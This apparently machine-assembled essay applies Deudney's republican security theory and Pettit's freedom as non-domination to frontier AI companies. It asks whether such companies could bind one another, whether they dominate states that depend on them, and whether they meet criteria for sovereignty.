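# Frontier AI companies as parties to a system of mutual restraint

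## What is republican security theory, and why are its parties states?

Republican security theory, which comes from the study of international relations, explains how people can be safe from one another's violence without falling under the power of whoever protects them. The political scientist Daniel Deudney gave the theory its fullest statement in *Bounding Power* (2007). He uses "republic" to mean a political association in which the people are sovereign and the holders of power limit one another. He draws the theory from earlier writing about republics, including Montesquieu's work and the *Federalist Papers*, the essays of 1787 and 1788 that defended the new American Constitution. The theory's main claim is that people must avoid both anarchy and hierarchy to be secure, and that technological change keeps enlarging the area within which they must do so.

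Deudney contrasts the theory with realism, which holds that states under no common authority must arm and form alliances against whoever threatens them. According to *Binding sovereigns* (Deudney, 1996), realists recognise two kinds of political order. There is hierarchy within a country, because the sovereign monopolises force, and anarchy between countries, softened by diplomatic recognition and the balance of power. Deudney thinks realists omit a third kind, in which the parties check one another and nobody rules. His examples of parties are cities, provinces and nations. Whether private companies could be parties to such an order is a newer question, and the answer depends on what the theory requires of a party.

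### Two dangers

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of a common authority. For Deudney, its danger depends on violence interdependence, meaning how easily actors in a given space can do one another grave harm. In the interview *Theory Talk #60*, he grades it as absent, weak, strong or intense. Two kingdoms separated by a mountain range can live without a common government. They may fight from time to time, but each has warning of an attack and room to recover from one. Neighbours in a town have no such warning or room. Where violence interdependence is intense, Deudney argues, anarchy is incompatible with security and people need real government. Where it is weak or strong, anarchy is unpleasant but tolerable.

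Security depends on restraints on violence. In his 2008 review of *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Takashi Inoguchi explains that these restraints may be material, such as a geographical barrier or the lack of advanced weapons, or people may have to construct them. Weapons and transport matter a great deal to Deudney because an invention can suddenly remove a material restraint. He argues that nuclear missiles did so for the whole planet, and that people can therefore no longer live safely with anarchy among states, as they once could. In the Theory Talks interview, he says that there are no good grounds for confident answers about how likely nuclear use is or what would follow it, and that all the major positions on nuclear weapons have weaker foundations than they should.

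Putting one authority in charge of all the force can end anarchy, but it creates the danger of hierarchy, because a government strong enough to stop its subjects from killing one another is also strong enough to kill them. *The Philadelphian system* (Deudney 1995) cites John Locke's remark that a person exposed to the arbitrary will of one man with 100,000 men at his command is worse off than a person exposed to 100,000 separate individuals. The danger remains under a mild ruler, because his subjects could not stop him if he changed. Republicans call this exposure domination. Deudney describes anarchy and hierarchy as "fundamentally alike" because neither gives people adequate restraints on violence against their bodies. The blog To Prove Nothing (2008) reproduces this passage in its notes on the first chapter of his book.

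Anarchy and hierarchy also reinforce each other. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 8 that if the American states became separate rivals, each would raise a standing army and strengthen its executive out of fear of the others, and their citizens would lose the liberty the armies were meant to defend. The political scientists Deudney and G. John Ikenberry make the same point about modern states in *The nature and sources of liberal international order* (1999). They argue that competition under anarchy strengthens each state against its own society, and that strong states are in turn harder to bring under any common arrangement.

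### Negarchy and co-binding

Deudney calls the third kind of order negarchy, in which mutual checks negate both anarchy and hierarchy. He draws the three as corners of a triangle rather than placing negarchy midway between the other two, where there would be a weak central government that might not restrain anyone. Restraint in a negarchy can be very strong. It comes from each participant's power to stop the others through vetoes, divided offices, elections, courts and the dispersal of arms. These checks can operate among the branches of one government or among several governments.

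States create such an order through mutual restraint, which Deudney also calls co-binding. Deudney and Ikenberry define it as a practice in which states try to tie one another down by locking each other into institutions that constrain them all. In balancing, as realists describe it, a state builds up its own arms or finds allies, leaving the rival it fears free to do the same. With co-binding, the state instead accepts a limit on itself to get the same limit on the rival. The binding must be reciprocal, because one-way binding is characteristic of hegemony or empire.

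### The American union, 1787 to 1861

Deudney's main case is the United States between the Constitution and the Civil War, which he calls the Philadelphian system after the city where the convention met. Thirteen states had left the British Empire and formed a loose league. Settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania had fought over the Wyoming Valley, and prominent Vermonters, whose territory was still outside the union, discussed a British protectorate. In 1786 debtors in western Massachusetts rebelled under a retired officer, Daniel Shays, and *The Philadelphian system* records that the state's militia refused to suppress them. The alarm this caused increased support for a stronger union. According to the abstract of the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The “Security Dilemma” and the Constitution of 1787* (2023), both supporters and opponents of the Constitution wanted a union better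 able to withstand foreign threats and its own disunion, but they disagreed over whether to ratify the plan at once and without amendments.

The union kept a very small standing army, and military power lay mainly in the state militias, as The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* describes. Congress could call the militias out against invasion and insurrection, but the states appointed their officers and trained them. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rose against a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington marched against them with militiamen from several states. In *Federalist* No. 46, James Madison had estimated that the largest regular army the country could support would number perhaps 25,000 or 30,000 men. In a clash with the states, it would face nearly half a million militiamen under officers of their own choosing.

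The states gave up the powers that made them dangerous to one another. The Constitution barred them from making treaties. They needed the consent of Congress to keep troops or warships in peacetime, or to go to war unless an enemy had invaded or was about to. Quarrels between states went to the Supreme Court. In exchange, each state got the same limits on all its neighbours and a share in running the common government. Madison called that government's powers "few and defined", and they dealt mostly with war, peace and foreign commerce.

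Several devices kept that common government from ruling the states. Each state had two senators whatever its size, chosen by its legislature. Congress, not the president, declared war, and it could fund an army for no more than two years at a time. The framers did put one man in command of the forces. They had considered copying Rome's paired consuls but decided against it, partly because of the Roman disaster at Cannae, where command was divided. Ultimate sovereignty belonged to the people, so neither the states nor the centre could claim final authority by right. Deudney judges that the result was neither a real state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate force, nor a system of independent states, because its members lacked the autonomy.

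The system lasted just over seventy years. Its weak point was the balance between the slaveholding South and the free North, which politicians maintained by admitting new states in pairs, such as Maine and Missouri. Every addition of territory reopened the bargain. Settlers fought over slavery in Kansas in the 1850s, and after Minnesota and Oregon entered in succession as free states, many Southerners thought the South could not recover its position unless the country expanded into the Caribbean. Meanwhile, the Senate had become less effective at protecting the states as such, because national parties cut across state lines and legislatures had stopped instructing their senators. A peace conference in Washington failed in early 1861. The dispersal of arms that had protected the states from the central government now let the seceding states field armies against it. The country that emerged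 from the war was much closer to an ordinary nation-state.

It is debatable how far this case applies elsewhere. Deudney's 1995 article concedes that the system depended partly on its time and place, and an ocean separated the union from the great powers. The union shielded the states from one another, but it protected only the states and their citizens. The slave states held millions of people in bondage, and Deudney notes the repeated aggression against Native American peoples. Still, the states of 1787 had armed forces, grievances and little trust in each other, and they disarmed toward one another without a conqueror forcing them to. The system's collapse is also instructive, because it came when growth shifted the balance that the rules had been written to preserve.

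### What a party must be able to do

Here, a party is an actor that takes on obligations in its own name and that others can hold to them. Deudney argues more from history than from lists of criteria, but his cases imply five requirements for being a party.

- A party controls the dangerous capability. Virginia's promise to keep the peace was worth something because Virginia commanded the Virginia militia.
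- It can commit its members. Massachusetts fell short of this in 1786, when its own militia would not march, and the force that eventually put down Shays's men ran on money from Boston merchants.
- It lasts. Restraint today in return for restraint in twenty years makes sense only if the other side will still exist, and the Constitution accordingly barred Congress from merging or dividing states without their consent.
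- Others can observe it well enough to notice cheating before the cheating becomes decisive.
- Preferably, it has checks inside it, so that a change of mood in one leader cannot undo the commitment. The Constitution guaranteed every state a republican form of government.

The last item is a preference because governments without such checks have also made agreements that held for a time, as the Soviet Union did on nuclear arms. But republics find it easier to make such agreements last, and Deudney and Ikenberry give several reasons. A government that already answers to courts and a legislature has institutions that can accommodate outside limits. Its decisions are visible, so they rarely surprise weaker partners, who can also press their case with its many offices and committees. When co-binding works, a country has less need for a strong and autonomous security apparatus. This makes it easier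 for a republic to remain one, which is a benefit an autocrat would not value.

The leading example is NATO, which added joint force planning and a common command to a promise of mutual defence. Its first secretary general, Lord Ismay, said its purpose was to keep the Russians out, the Americans in and the Germans down. The European Coal and Steel Community pooled the industries on which war depended, and its common authority could give orders directly to mining and steel firms because their governments had signed the treaty.

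Neither example is a clean test. Western Europe faced the Soviet Union and relied on American protection, and a realist can explain much of the cooperation by those two facts. Deudney and Ikenberry accept that the Soviet threat supplied much of the impetus, but reply that the plans for the Western order predated the full Cold War and that realism predicted NATO would decay once the Soviet Union was gone. NATO has outlived the Soviet Union by more than three decades, though Russia's return as a threat makes this weaker evidence against realism. The League of Nations, an earlier attempt by liberal states to bind one another, failed.

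In a review, Inoguchi complains that the route to a larger union remains unclear, particularly how to get there without the bloodshed or rigid hierarchy that the theory is meant to prevent. John J. Reilly, in a 2007 review that *The Long View* (2020) reposted, doubts that procedures are enough. He argues that republican institutions need honest, public-spirited people to run them, and that plenty of failed states have had splendid constitutions. His objection applies to any party whose checks exist mainly on paper.

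Actors other than states appear in Deudney's work mainly as a threat. He wants to combine several schools of nuclear thought, including the theorists of "omniviolence", who worry about weapons leaking to groups that are hard to deter. Reilly thinks Deudney has trouble imagining any way to deal with such groups. A company differs from a terrorist network because it has a registered address, assets that a court can seize and owners who want to keep those assets. It also differs from a state such as Virginia because it has no territory, citizens or army.

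That difference matters for artificial intelligence because a few private firms, the frontier AI companies, train the systems at or near the highest capability available. Much of the dangerous capability therefore sits with their staff and in the data centres they own or rent. A government that promises to limit such systems is making a promise about people and machines that it does not run. A company can make promises about its own systems, but its home state, the state whose law and force reach its headquarters, staff and data centres, may order it to break them. Competitors may also buy the company, or it may go bankrupt. In 1787 the same actor controlled the capability, had authority over the members and was long-lived, but with AI no single actor may have all three.

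The companies could fit into a system of mutual restraint in three ways. They could join as parties in their own right, accepting limits and inspecting one another much as the American states did. Their home states could make the agreement and pass its terms down to them, as European governments did with coal and steel. Or the home states may have to begin with subordination, gaining a settled ability to make a company obey on matters of grave danger, before anyone can rely on a promise from either the state or the company.

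## When does a company's power over people and states count as domination?

Companies need to be restrained only if they hold the kind of power that republican theorists fear. A firm can be large, rich and hard to avoid without dominating anyone. Deudney asks who can do violence to whom, and most companies are harmless by that measure. The philosopher Philip Pettit asks more broadly who must live subject to someone else's will. His test covers an employer's power to dismiss workers and a supplier's power to cut off customers, as well as a ruler's power to kill, so it can apply to a company that owns no weapons.

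### Freedom as non-domination

Pettit starts from ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. Suppose a slave's kindly master never punishes him or gives him orders, so he spends his days as he likes. Isaiah Berlin, who defended freedom as non-interference, compared a free choice to a set of open doors, and every door in front of this slave is open. But Pettit argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that the master is a doorkeeper who could shut any of them whenever he pleased. The slave can go through only with the master's permission, which gives him good reason to flatter the master. Pettit calls what the slave lacks freedom as non-domination.

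Domination is the power to interfere at will in another's choices. One agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving or manipulating the chooser about it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, also counts a credible threat to do any of these. On Pettit's view only agents can dominate, but companies can be agents as well as people. A drought may ruin a farmer without dominating him, because it has no will for him to depend on.

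Whether a company's power counts as domination depends largely on whether the company can use it at will. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes an early formula of Pettit's, in which the dominating party can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain choices of the other. Such a power stops being domination once the people exposed to it control it, so that the holder can use it only on their terms. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains this with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. She obstructs him, but on his own terms, so she does not dominate him. She would dominate him if she kept the key because she thought it good for him. This would be true even if she acted from kindness or sincere moral conviction, because she could change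 her mind, so the check on her power has to come from outside her.

A power is uncontrolled when its holder knows about it, could use it now with little difficulty or penalty, and is held back only by their own wishes or scruples. The people exposed to it have no say over its terms and nobody to appeal to. These conditions come in degrees. A mugger's power over a passer-by lasts a few minutes, while an employer's may last a career. Pettit also reserves the serious complaint of domination for power over basic liberties, the choices people need to live properly in their own society, such as speech, movement, association and work. His rough standard is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A shop that may refuse to sell someone shoes does not dominate him if another shop stands next door.

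Republican theorists also distinguish domination by private parties (dominium) from domination by the state (imperium). In Pettit's scheme, as Simpson summarises it, the state protects citizens from dominium through criminal law and social policy, and citizens protect themselves from imperium through elections, protest and, in the extreme case, revolution. A company's power over its customers looks like a clear case of dominium, for which the remedy is a good law and a government willing to enforce it.

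### Companies with public powers

The political theorist Ugur Aytac thinks this division of labour breaks down for social media companies. In an article also called *Digital Domination*, Aytac (2022) proposes classifying domination by the choices it threatens rather than by who holds the power. A husband who controls his wife's housework and social life dominates her privately. If he can also stop her from exercising her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen too. Aytac thinks social media companies have this second kind of power, which he calls "quasi-public domination", because they decide what political speech to remove and what to make visible. He thinks corporate lobbying is different because a lobbyist resembles someone who persuades a slave's master to treat the slave worse, whereas a platform resembles a second master.

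Citizens control their government partly through public debate, and the government protects them from private power. A company that can narrow that debate therefore weakens the government's check on the company. State regulation is still a reasonable remedy, but the state may not be independent of the company it regulates.

Aytac's case is stronger for the power to delete than for the power to rank, because platforms can undoubtedly close accounts, but it is less clear how much ranking shifts opinions. He argues that feeds built to maximise engagement push people towards like-minded content and make calm discussion across political lines harder. Hamilton, who makes similar claims, concedes that newer research dispels some of the fear that algorithms radicalise their users, but holds that the power compromises liberty whether or not it has that effect. Domination does not require harm, but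 it does require a real capacity to affect people, and an algorithm that could hardly shift anyone's opinions would give its owner little power over them.

Hamilton extends the argument to artificial intelligence. Most of his cases are advertising and social media algorithms, but one concerns a frontier AI company. In 2024 Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI blocked his access to end the bid. Hamilton allows that the decision may have been reasonable, but he objects that a company made a decision about who could stand for office and the people affected had no power over the company. He adds that such firms operate across many countries and develop products faster than legislatures respond, and he wants supranational institutions to hold them to account.

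Hamilton argues that being able to leave a company's services protects people less than it seems to. Leaving may mean giving up email, document storage and perhaps a job, and those who leave still live under politicians whom the remaining users helped to elect.

Radical republicans take the point about leaving further. They first argued that a worker who can quit any particular employer still has to sell his work to one of the people who own workplaces, so the pattern of ownership dominates him even if each employer is decent. In the digital version of the argument, a few firms hold most of the data, computing power and expertise. Businesses and governments build on what these firms supply, and habit makes the arrangement look natural. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, many European governments relied on Google's and Apple's systems for their contact-tracing apps. On this view, a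 right to leave one company or a consent form on its website does little to reduce the dependence.

Pettit agrees that poverty, social norms and unequal bargaining power more or less ensure that some people will fall under the power of others, but he insists that persons and corporate bodies do the dominating. If the radicals are right, restraining one company leaves its customers dependent on another, and the remedy has to address ownership itself, through public-utility rules or publicly owned alternatives. That would be a problem for any scheme of mutual restraint among companies, because a company can promise not to use its own power, but nobody can make that promise for a whole market.

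### Companies and peoples

Pettit (2016), in *The globalized republican ideal*, extends this standard from individuals to whole peoples. He thinks they should not live under the domination of another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. *The Domination of States* (2016) traces his reasoning to the observation that dominating a state entails dominating its citizens. Citizens' votes control only their own government, so they count for less if ministers must consider what a foreign company will tolerate before acting.

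Pettit adds a separate demand, that states should not dominate their own members, and the two demands can conflict. Hamilton recalls that Myanmar's ruling military used Facebook to incite hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, which left the company to decide whether to block a government's messages. Blocking them would have been right, but the company would also have been using uncontrolled power over a state. The Rohingya had no control over the military or the company.

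### A ministry that depends on one company

In a hypothetical case, a ministry runs its cyber defence on a single foreign company's AI model, which monitors its networks, detects intruders and repairs weak points. The terms of service let the company withdraw the model at any time, for any reason. The company has never done so, and its executives think well of the ministry. Ukraine's armed forces have depended similarly on Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX.

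The company can interfere with this ministry by withdrawing its service, because the ministry has let its analysts go and rebuilt its systems around the model. Withdrawal would leave it worse off than if it had never signed. The company might object that it is merely free to stop providing a service. That would be fair if the ministry were a new customer, because a vendor who turns away a new customer takes nothing from them, and Pettit does not count wanting someone's patronage as subjection to their power.

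The company can also use the threat of withdrawal to influence other decisions. If the cabinet is considering a tax on the company, the company can make the loss of its cyber defence a penalty for imposing the tax. This fits Pettit's description of interference by attaching a penalty. Ministers can take the penalty into account even if nobody at the company mentions it. Pettit's own example is an employer who could sack an employee for speaking out about politics but lets him speak. The company dominates the ministry in the same way wherever fear of withdrawal might sway a decision. Its good record makes withdrawal less likely but does not reduce its power to withdraw.

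A second supplier can reduce the company's domination of the ministry, depending on how quickly the ministry can switch. If a rival model is already running and can take over within minutes, withdrawal becomes a nuisance and the domination almost vanishes. If switching takes three months, the first company keeps its power over the ministry for that long, and a ministry in the middle of an attack may not be able to wait. The second supplier must also be independent of the first, because two companies that rent the same data centres or answer to the same home state could both become unavailable on the same day.

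An enforceable contract also changes whether a company's power counts as domination. If the company must give a year's notice and pay substantial damages to leave, it can no longer do so with impunity, and its power shrinks as the damages rise. A contract that either side can terminate for convenience would not have this effect. Neither would a published policy that the company can rewrite, because only the company's own good intentions would restrain it.

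The contract might allow the company to suspend the model in certain cases, such as the ministry using it to attack hospitals. If the ministry agreed to those cases and someone else judges whether one has arisen, the company, like the friend with the key, can interfere without dominating. But the contract binds only the parties who signed it. If the company's home state orders it to stop serving foreign governments, the ministry may win its lawsuit and still have no model, because it depended on a foreign government as well as on a company.

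A court can restrain a company that cuts off a ministry's service, if it can act in time. Damages awarded five years later would compensate the treasury, but attackers would already have emptied the ministry's network, so the court would have to order the service restored within hours. It would also have to be independent and able to enforce its order. A court in the ministry's own country may be unable to compel engineers abroad, while a court in the company's home state can compel them but may defer to its own government on security. A spare supplier would probably protect the ministry better than a court would. The remedy can also go too far, because if the ministry's government could seize the company whenever it liked, the government would dominate the company.

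### Does the account find domination everywhere?

Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that Pettit's theory condemns too much. As Pettit reports the criticism, Kolodny objects that republicans worry about mere possibilities. Any group of people could band together and attack you. If a possible attack is enough for domination, and a group can dominate, then everybody is dominated all the time. The ministry could not then use the theory to distinguish its supplier's power over it from that of any crowd in the street.

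Pettit replies that the objection fails to distinguish an agent that has the power to interfere with you from one that might come into being or acquire that power. The first already dominates you, however unlikely it is to act, whereas the second is a cause for concern only in proportion to how likely that is to happen. A company that can switch off the ministry's model tonight dominates the ministry. A start-up that may one day become the only supplier does not, but a prudent ministry would watch it.

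This answer fits companies well, since they have boards, officers and ways of reaching decisions, but it fits less well when a company is unaware of its own power. Pettit holds that an agent must be aware of its power to interfere in order to have it. Suppose a contractor built the ministry's defences on the company's model without telling the company. On Pettit's test there is no domination until someone at the company notices, yet the ministry's networks are just as exposed before then. Security planners would want to count that earlier exposure too.

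Kolodny would replace domination with subordination, by which he means standing as an inferior to another natural person. He thinks it a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. On his view, the company as such cannot subordinate the ministry or its citizens, and any complaint would have to concern the people who run it. Goodwill also matters more in his theory than in Pettit's. Pettit illustrates this with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law and culture of the time give Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald wishes her well and regrets his power, the subordination ends, but the domination remains until the law changes. By the same reasoning, a well-meaning AI company could end subordination by behaving well. People who must rely on the company through several changes of management have reason to prefer Pettit's standard.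 Kolodny is persuasive, though, that unequal power matters less when it is brief, limited or easy to escape, and the ministry example supports this.

Simpson's objection is harder to answer. He imagines three Masters and one Slave. No Master is strong enough to coerce the Slave alone, but any two could do it together, and all three happen to be benevolent. Simpson argues that the Slave is still unfree, because only the Masters' goodwill restrains them and he still has reason to ingratiate himself with them. But a people that controls its government has the same sort of power, which its members hold only jointly. If the Masters have no power over the Slave until they combine, then the people have no power over the government until they combine, and the government dominates everyone. If the people do have that power, they could also turn it on any individual. Either way, nobody has republican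 freedom. Simpson concludes that people must rely on one another's civic virtue, which Pettit's theory was meant to make unnecessary.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes bodies that make plans from teams that only carry them out. A town council can choose whatever response it thinks best, while the lifeguards it hires have a few ready plans, such as one for a swimmer caught in a current and one for a swimmer with cramp. Pettit thinks citizens who check their government resemble the lifeguards. Their constitution gives them plans for voting, suing officials and protesting, but none for persecuting a neighbour. Similarly, drivers who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road cannot use those rules to organise an attack on cyclists.

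The reply works as long as people keep to their existing plans. Pettit admits that they can go beyond them, as Americans did in adopting the Constitution of 1787, but he treats this as a power that a people might acquire, not one it already holds. Simpson's example of a Dalit, a member of India's lowest caste group, at a village well shows that a group sometimes needs very little preparation, since one angry villager may have to persuade only one other. Still, Pettit asks for adequate security, not perfect insulation from other people, and a company's board can usually agree on what to do far more easily than a nation can.

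The puzzle is sharper for AI companies because there are few of them and each already has a way of making decisions. A ministry that spreads its work across three suppliers is much like the Slave with three Masters, safe from each but exposed to all of them together. By Pettit's reasoning, this need not count as domination while the companies have no means of acting jointly, but an agreement among them could provide one. Suppose they all agree to cut off any customer that one of them finds to have misused a model. The agreement restrains each company from selling to dangerous customers, but it also gives the group a joint power over every ministry that none of them had alone. Whether that power is domination depends on who can trigger the cut-off, who can appeal against it, and whether the companies can change the rules by themselves.

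## What makes a company sovereign, and do AI companies qualify?

Sovereignty usually means supreme authority over a territory and the people who live there. A company can dominate a ministry without being sovereign, because its home state may have the same sort of power over the company. A sovereign company could bargain with states as one ruler does with another, because nobody could overrule its promises or order it to break them.

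Scholars of corporate sovereignty disagree about where a company's authority comes from. Some trace it to a grant from the state, which the state could change or withdraw. Others think companies can acquire authority of their own, or that a company governs whenever people cannot do without its services.

### Where a company's authority comes from

The political theorist David Ciepley argues in *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property* that shareholders do not own a corporation's assets. A partner who leaves a traditional partnership takes out a share of its property, whereas a shareholder who wants to leave must find a buyer for the shares. A shareholder's personal creditors can seize those shares but not the corporation's buildings or bank accounts. The assets belong to the corporation itself, a legal entity that people cannot fully create by private contract. Because the board runs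 the corporation before it issues any shares, Ciepley concludes that the board's authority comes from the charter, and therefore from the state that granted the charter. Ciepley's *Beyond Public and Private* calls corporations "franchise governments" for this reason.

If Ciepley is right, a state may ask something of an AI company in return for its charter. He only asks whether the US Constitution's guarantee of a republican form of government might even entitle workers to elect the board. That would be a stretch, because the clause protects the states of the union. A more serious limit is that his account applies to every corporation, including an incorporated local bakery. It explains what they all owe to the state, but not why a few become powerful enough to be a concern for the state.

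*Corporate Sovereignty* (Barkan, 2013) argues that the Anglo-American corporation and the modern state grew from one legal root, "legally sanctioned immunity from law", meaning that the law exempts certain bodies from rules that bind everyone else. Barkan thinks it is a mistake to treat law as merely a limit on companies. His dissertation, *A Genealogy of the Corporate Person*, describes how corporations once controlled territory, held monopolies on legitimate force and had power over life and death. During the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, lawyers recast corporations as part of a private economy that people no longer saw as political.

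Online platforms received such an exemption fairly recently. Kohl points out that many states gave them sweeping immunities in the 1990s and early 2000s, and so handed them control over the network. Barkan warns that some attempts to control corporations reinforce the powers they oppose. A frontier AI licence, for instance, could restrain the companies that hold it while protecting them from competitors. Barkan's claim about a shared root is hard to test, but legislators can act on his warning without settling that claim.

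The historian Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) treats the English East India Company as a political body well before it conquered Bengal in the mid-eighteenth century. The research blog Whites Writing Whiteness, in *The company-state and sovereignty*, quotes him as taking the Company as "the body politic on its own terms" and refusing to call it "semi-sovereign" or "state-like". The modern state had not yet taken shape, and towns, universities and guilds also held powers of rule, as Peers (2012) explains in a review of the book, so a company that governed people was less odd than it seems now. The Company struck coins and pursued a foreign policy that did not always match the government's. But it needed the Admiralty to protect its sea routes, and it gave up some autonomy to get that help.

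To learn how the East India Company's leaders understood their authority, the political scientist Swati Srivastava read the records of 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders, held between 1678 and 1795. In *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), she found that they first described sovereignty as a privilege delegated by the Crown and Parliament. After the conquest of Bengal, they claimed it as their own right. A court ruling in the 1680s had already contained both ideas. The judges traced the Company's powers to the king, but added that its long possession of the trade "will in time give a right".

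Srivastava generalises from this history in *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*. She contrasts "Idealized Sovereignty", in which all final authority is public and belongs to the state, with "Lived Sovereignty", in which public and private bodies govern together, whether through contracts, through shared institutions or out of public view. In an E-International Relations interview, she applies this to AI. European governments regulate AI companies through the EU's AI Act, but they need American firms' help to build a "European sovereign cloud". She expects states to seek control both over AI and through it.

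On this view, a state that relies on a company has not necessarily lost its sovereignty, since states have always relied on private partners. But if all sovereignty is hybrid, we need a way to tell a powerful contractor from a rival ruler. The East India Company's records suggest asking whether a company treats its powers as something a state can take back.

In the LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that a large platform can govern a function, such as commerce or room-letting, wherever it takes place, rather than a territory. Amazon sets the terms on which other firms sell through it and judges disputes between buyers and sellers. Pasquale draws on the lawyer Robert Lee Hale, who thought government existed wherever some people could give orders and others had to obey or suffer a penalty. Cities competing for Amazon's second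 headquarters treated the company rather like a visiting ruler. Stonecrest, Georgia, offered to carve out 345 acres as "Amazon, Georgia" and let the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, become its mayor.

Hale's definition is too broad to identify sovereigns, because it also fits a strict landlord. Pasquale attributes Amazon's power partly to the state's retreat. Buyers take their complaints to Amazon because small claims courts are overwhelmed and American law has made class actions harder to bring. A legislature could reverse some of that by repairing the courts.

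### Seven criteria

The political scientist Stephen Krasner separated four things that states mean by sovereignty. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, apply his distinctions to AI policy:

- Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders, such as goods, people, money and data.
- Domestic sovereignty is the way a state organises public authority at home, and its ability to exercise effective control.
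- Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside powers from authority within a territory.
- International legal sovereignty is mutual recognition among states.

A state can have some of these and lack others. Taiwan controls its own territory, for example, but few states recognise it.

Krasner's distinctions also help separate a company that weakens a state's sovereignty from one that acquires sovereignty itself. When OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islets as disputed between South Korea and Japan, it contradicted the South Korean government, which considers them its territory. An American company was affecting what South Koreans heard about their country, and Yew and colleagues treat this as a matter of Westphalian sovereignty. But OpenAI gained no authority over South Korea, and the episode prompted South Koreans to develop their own language models.

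The theories suggest seven criteria for a sovereign company. Territory and force come from the classic picture of the state, and revenue and foreign relations come from the East India Company's record. Ciepley and Pasquale both emphasise rule over persons. Recognition corresponds to Krasner's international legal sovereignty. The last criterion is a final say that nobody can overrule, which the French jurist Jean Bodin and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought essential. Srivastava notes that Bodin and Hobbes were proposing a cure for the disorder around them and that authority in the Europe of their day was much more mixed. A final say is therefore a strict standard that many early modern rulers would have failed.

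### How AI companies measure up

AI companies most resemble states in their size. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, report that firms such as Google, Amazon and OpenAI have valuations above the gross domestic product (GDP) of many small countries. This comparison can mislead, because a valuation is the price of all the profits investors expect in future, while GDP measures one year's output. Singh and Reuel suggest comparing a company's revenue with a state's GDP instead, though revenue, unlike GDP, includes what a company pays its suppliers.

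Computing power is more concentrated than wealth. Caplan and Mateen report in *Global health suffers when corporate AI sovereigns reign* that Nvidia supplies 80 to 90 per cent of the chips on which companies train advanced AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Google operate most of the data centres that hold these chips, and a few laboratories train the leading models there. The firms also invest in one another, in deals that analysts value at more than US$800 billion. The industry is powerful, but a laboratory that rents its computers from one firm and relies on another for chips is hardly self-sufficient.

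| Criterion | What it requires | Frontier AI companies | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Land under the company's own authority | Their data centres stand on land that states govern. Stargate, a project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, aims to invest up to $500 billion in American computing infrastructure by 2029. | No |
| Force | Troops or weapons under its command | None has an army. OpenAI reported in 2024 that criminal groups were using its models in cyber operations and judged the help incremental, but it has since built far stronger models. | In part |
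| Rule over persons | Rules that people must obey or pay a penalty | They set terms of use and can close accounts. Singh and Reuel give Meta 3.35 billion daily users in 2025, mostly of its social media and messaging apps. | In part |
| Revenue | Power to tax | They live on sales and investment. A customer can refuse to buy, but a taxpayer cannot refuse to pay. | No |
| Foreign relations | Power to make treaties, war and peace | They lobby, sign contracts with governments and choose which countries to serve, but make no treaties. | In part |
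| Recognition | Acceptance by states as an equal | States deal with them as companies under national law. | No |
| Final say | No higher authority | Courts and governments in their home states can give them orders. | No |

Rule over persons is the strongest of the three partial cases. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) describes frontier laboratories as centralised in three ways, because the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and changes the rules of access by itself. This description fits Google better than laboratories that rent their data centres. But every frontier company can rewrite its terms without a vote by its users, which is dominium in Pettit's sense.

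Force is harder to classify. An AI model that can break into computer networks lets its owner do harm far from home. By Deudney's standard of violence interdependence, this capability matters whether or not anyone calls it an army. But it does not give the company a monopoly on legitimate force anywhere. A company that attacked a foreign power station would commit a crime, and its home state could arrest the people responsible.

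A company can act deliberately in foreign affairs or simply provide the setting in which others act. A student project at Columbia SIPA (2025), the university's school of international affairs, divided technology companies' roles into objects, arenas and actors. It treated Starlink as an actor when its satellites allowed Iranians to get around internet shutdowns, and the social media company X as an actor that failed in its clash with Brazil. X's defeat suggests that a state can sometimes prevail over a foreign company that has no physical control over the state's territory.

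AI companies' claim to sovereignty is weakest on having the final say. According to Blockchain Commons, Anthropic disabled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer in 2026 to comply with an American national-security order. The account was written by a campaigner for computing that users control themselves, and it supports that cause. If it is accurate, a government stopped a frontier company from offering those models to anyone almost overnight. Anthropic has also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for some purposes, so American companies do not always do what the government wants, but refusing one customer is much less than having the final say.

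### Two papers on AI companies and states

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* questions the common view that states and AI companies compete for a fixed amount of power. Singh and Reuel define power as one side's ability to influence, constrain or enable the other. They sort the relationship into four modes: a company can strengthen or weaken a state, and a state can strengthen or weaken a company. Each mode has political, economic and technical mechanisms. For example, a state might weaken a company by fining it or cutting off its electricity, and a company might deter regulation by threatening to move abroad.

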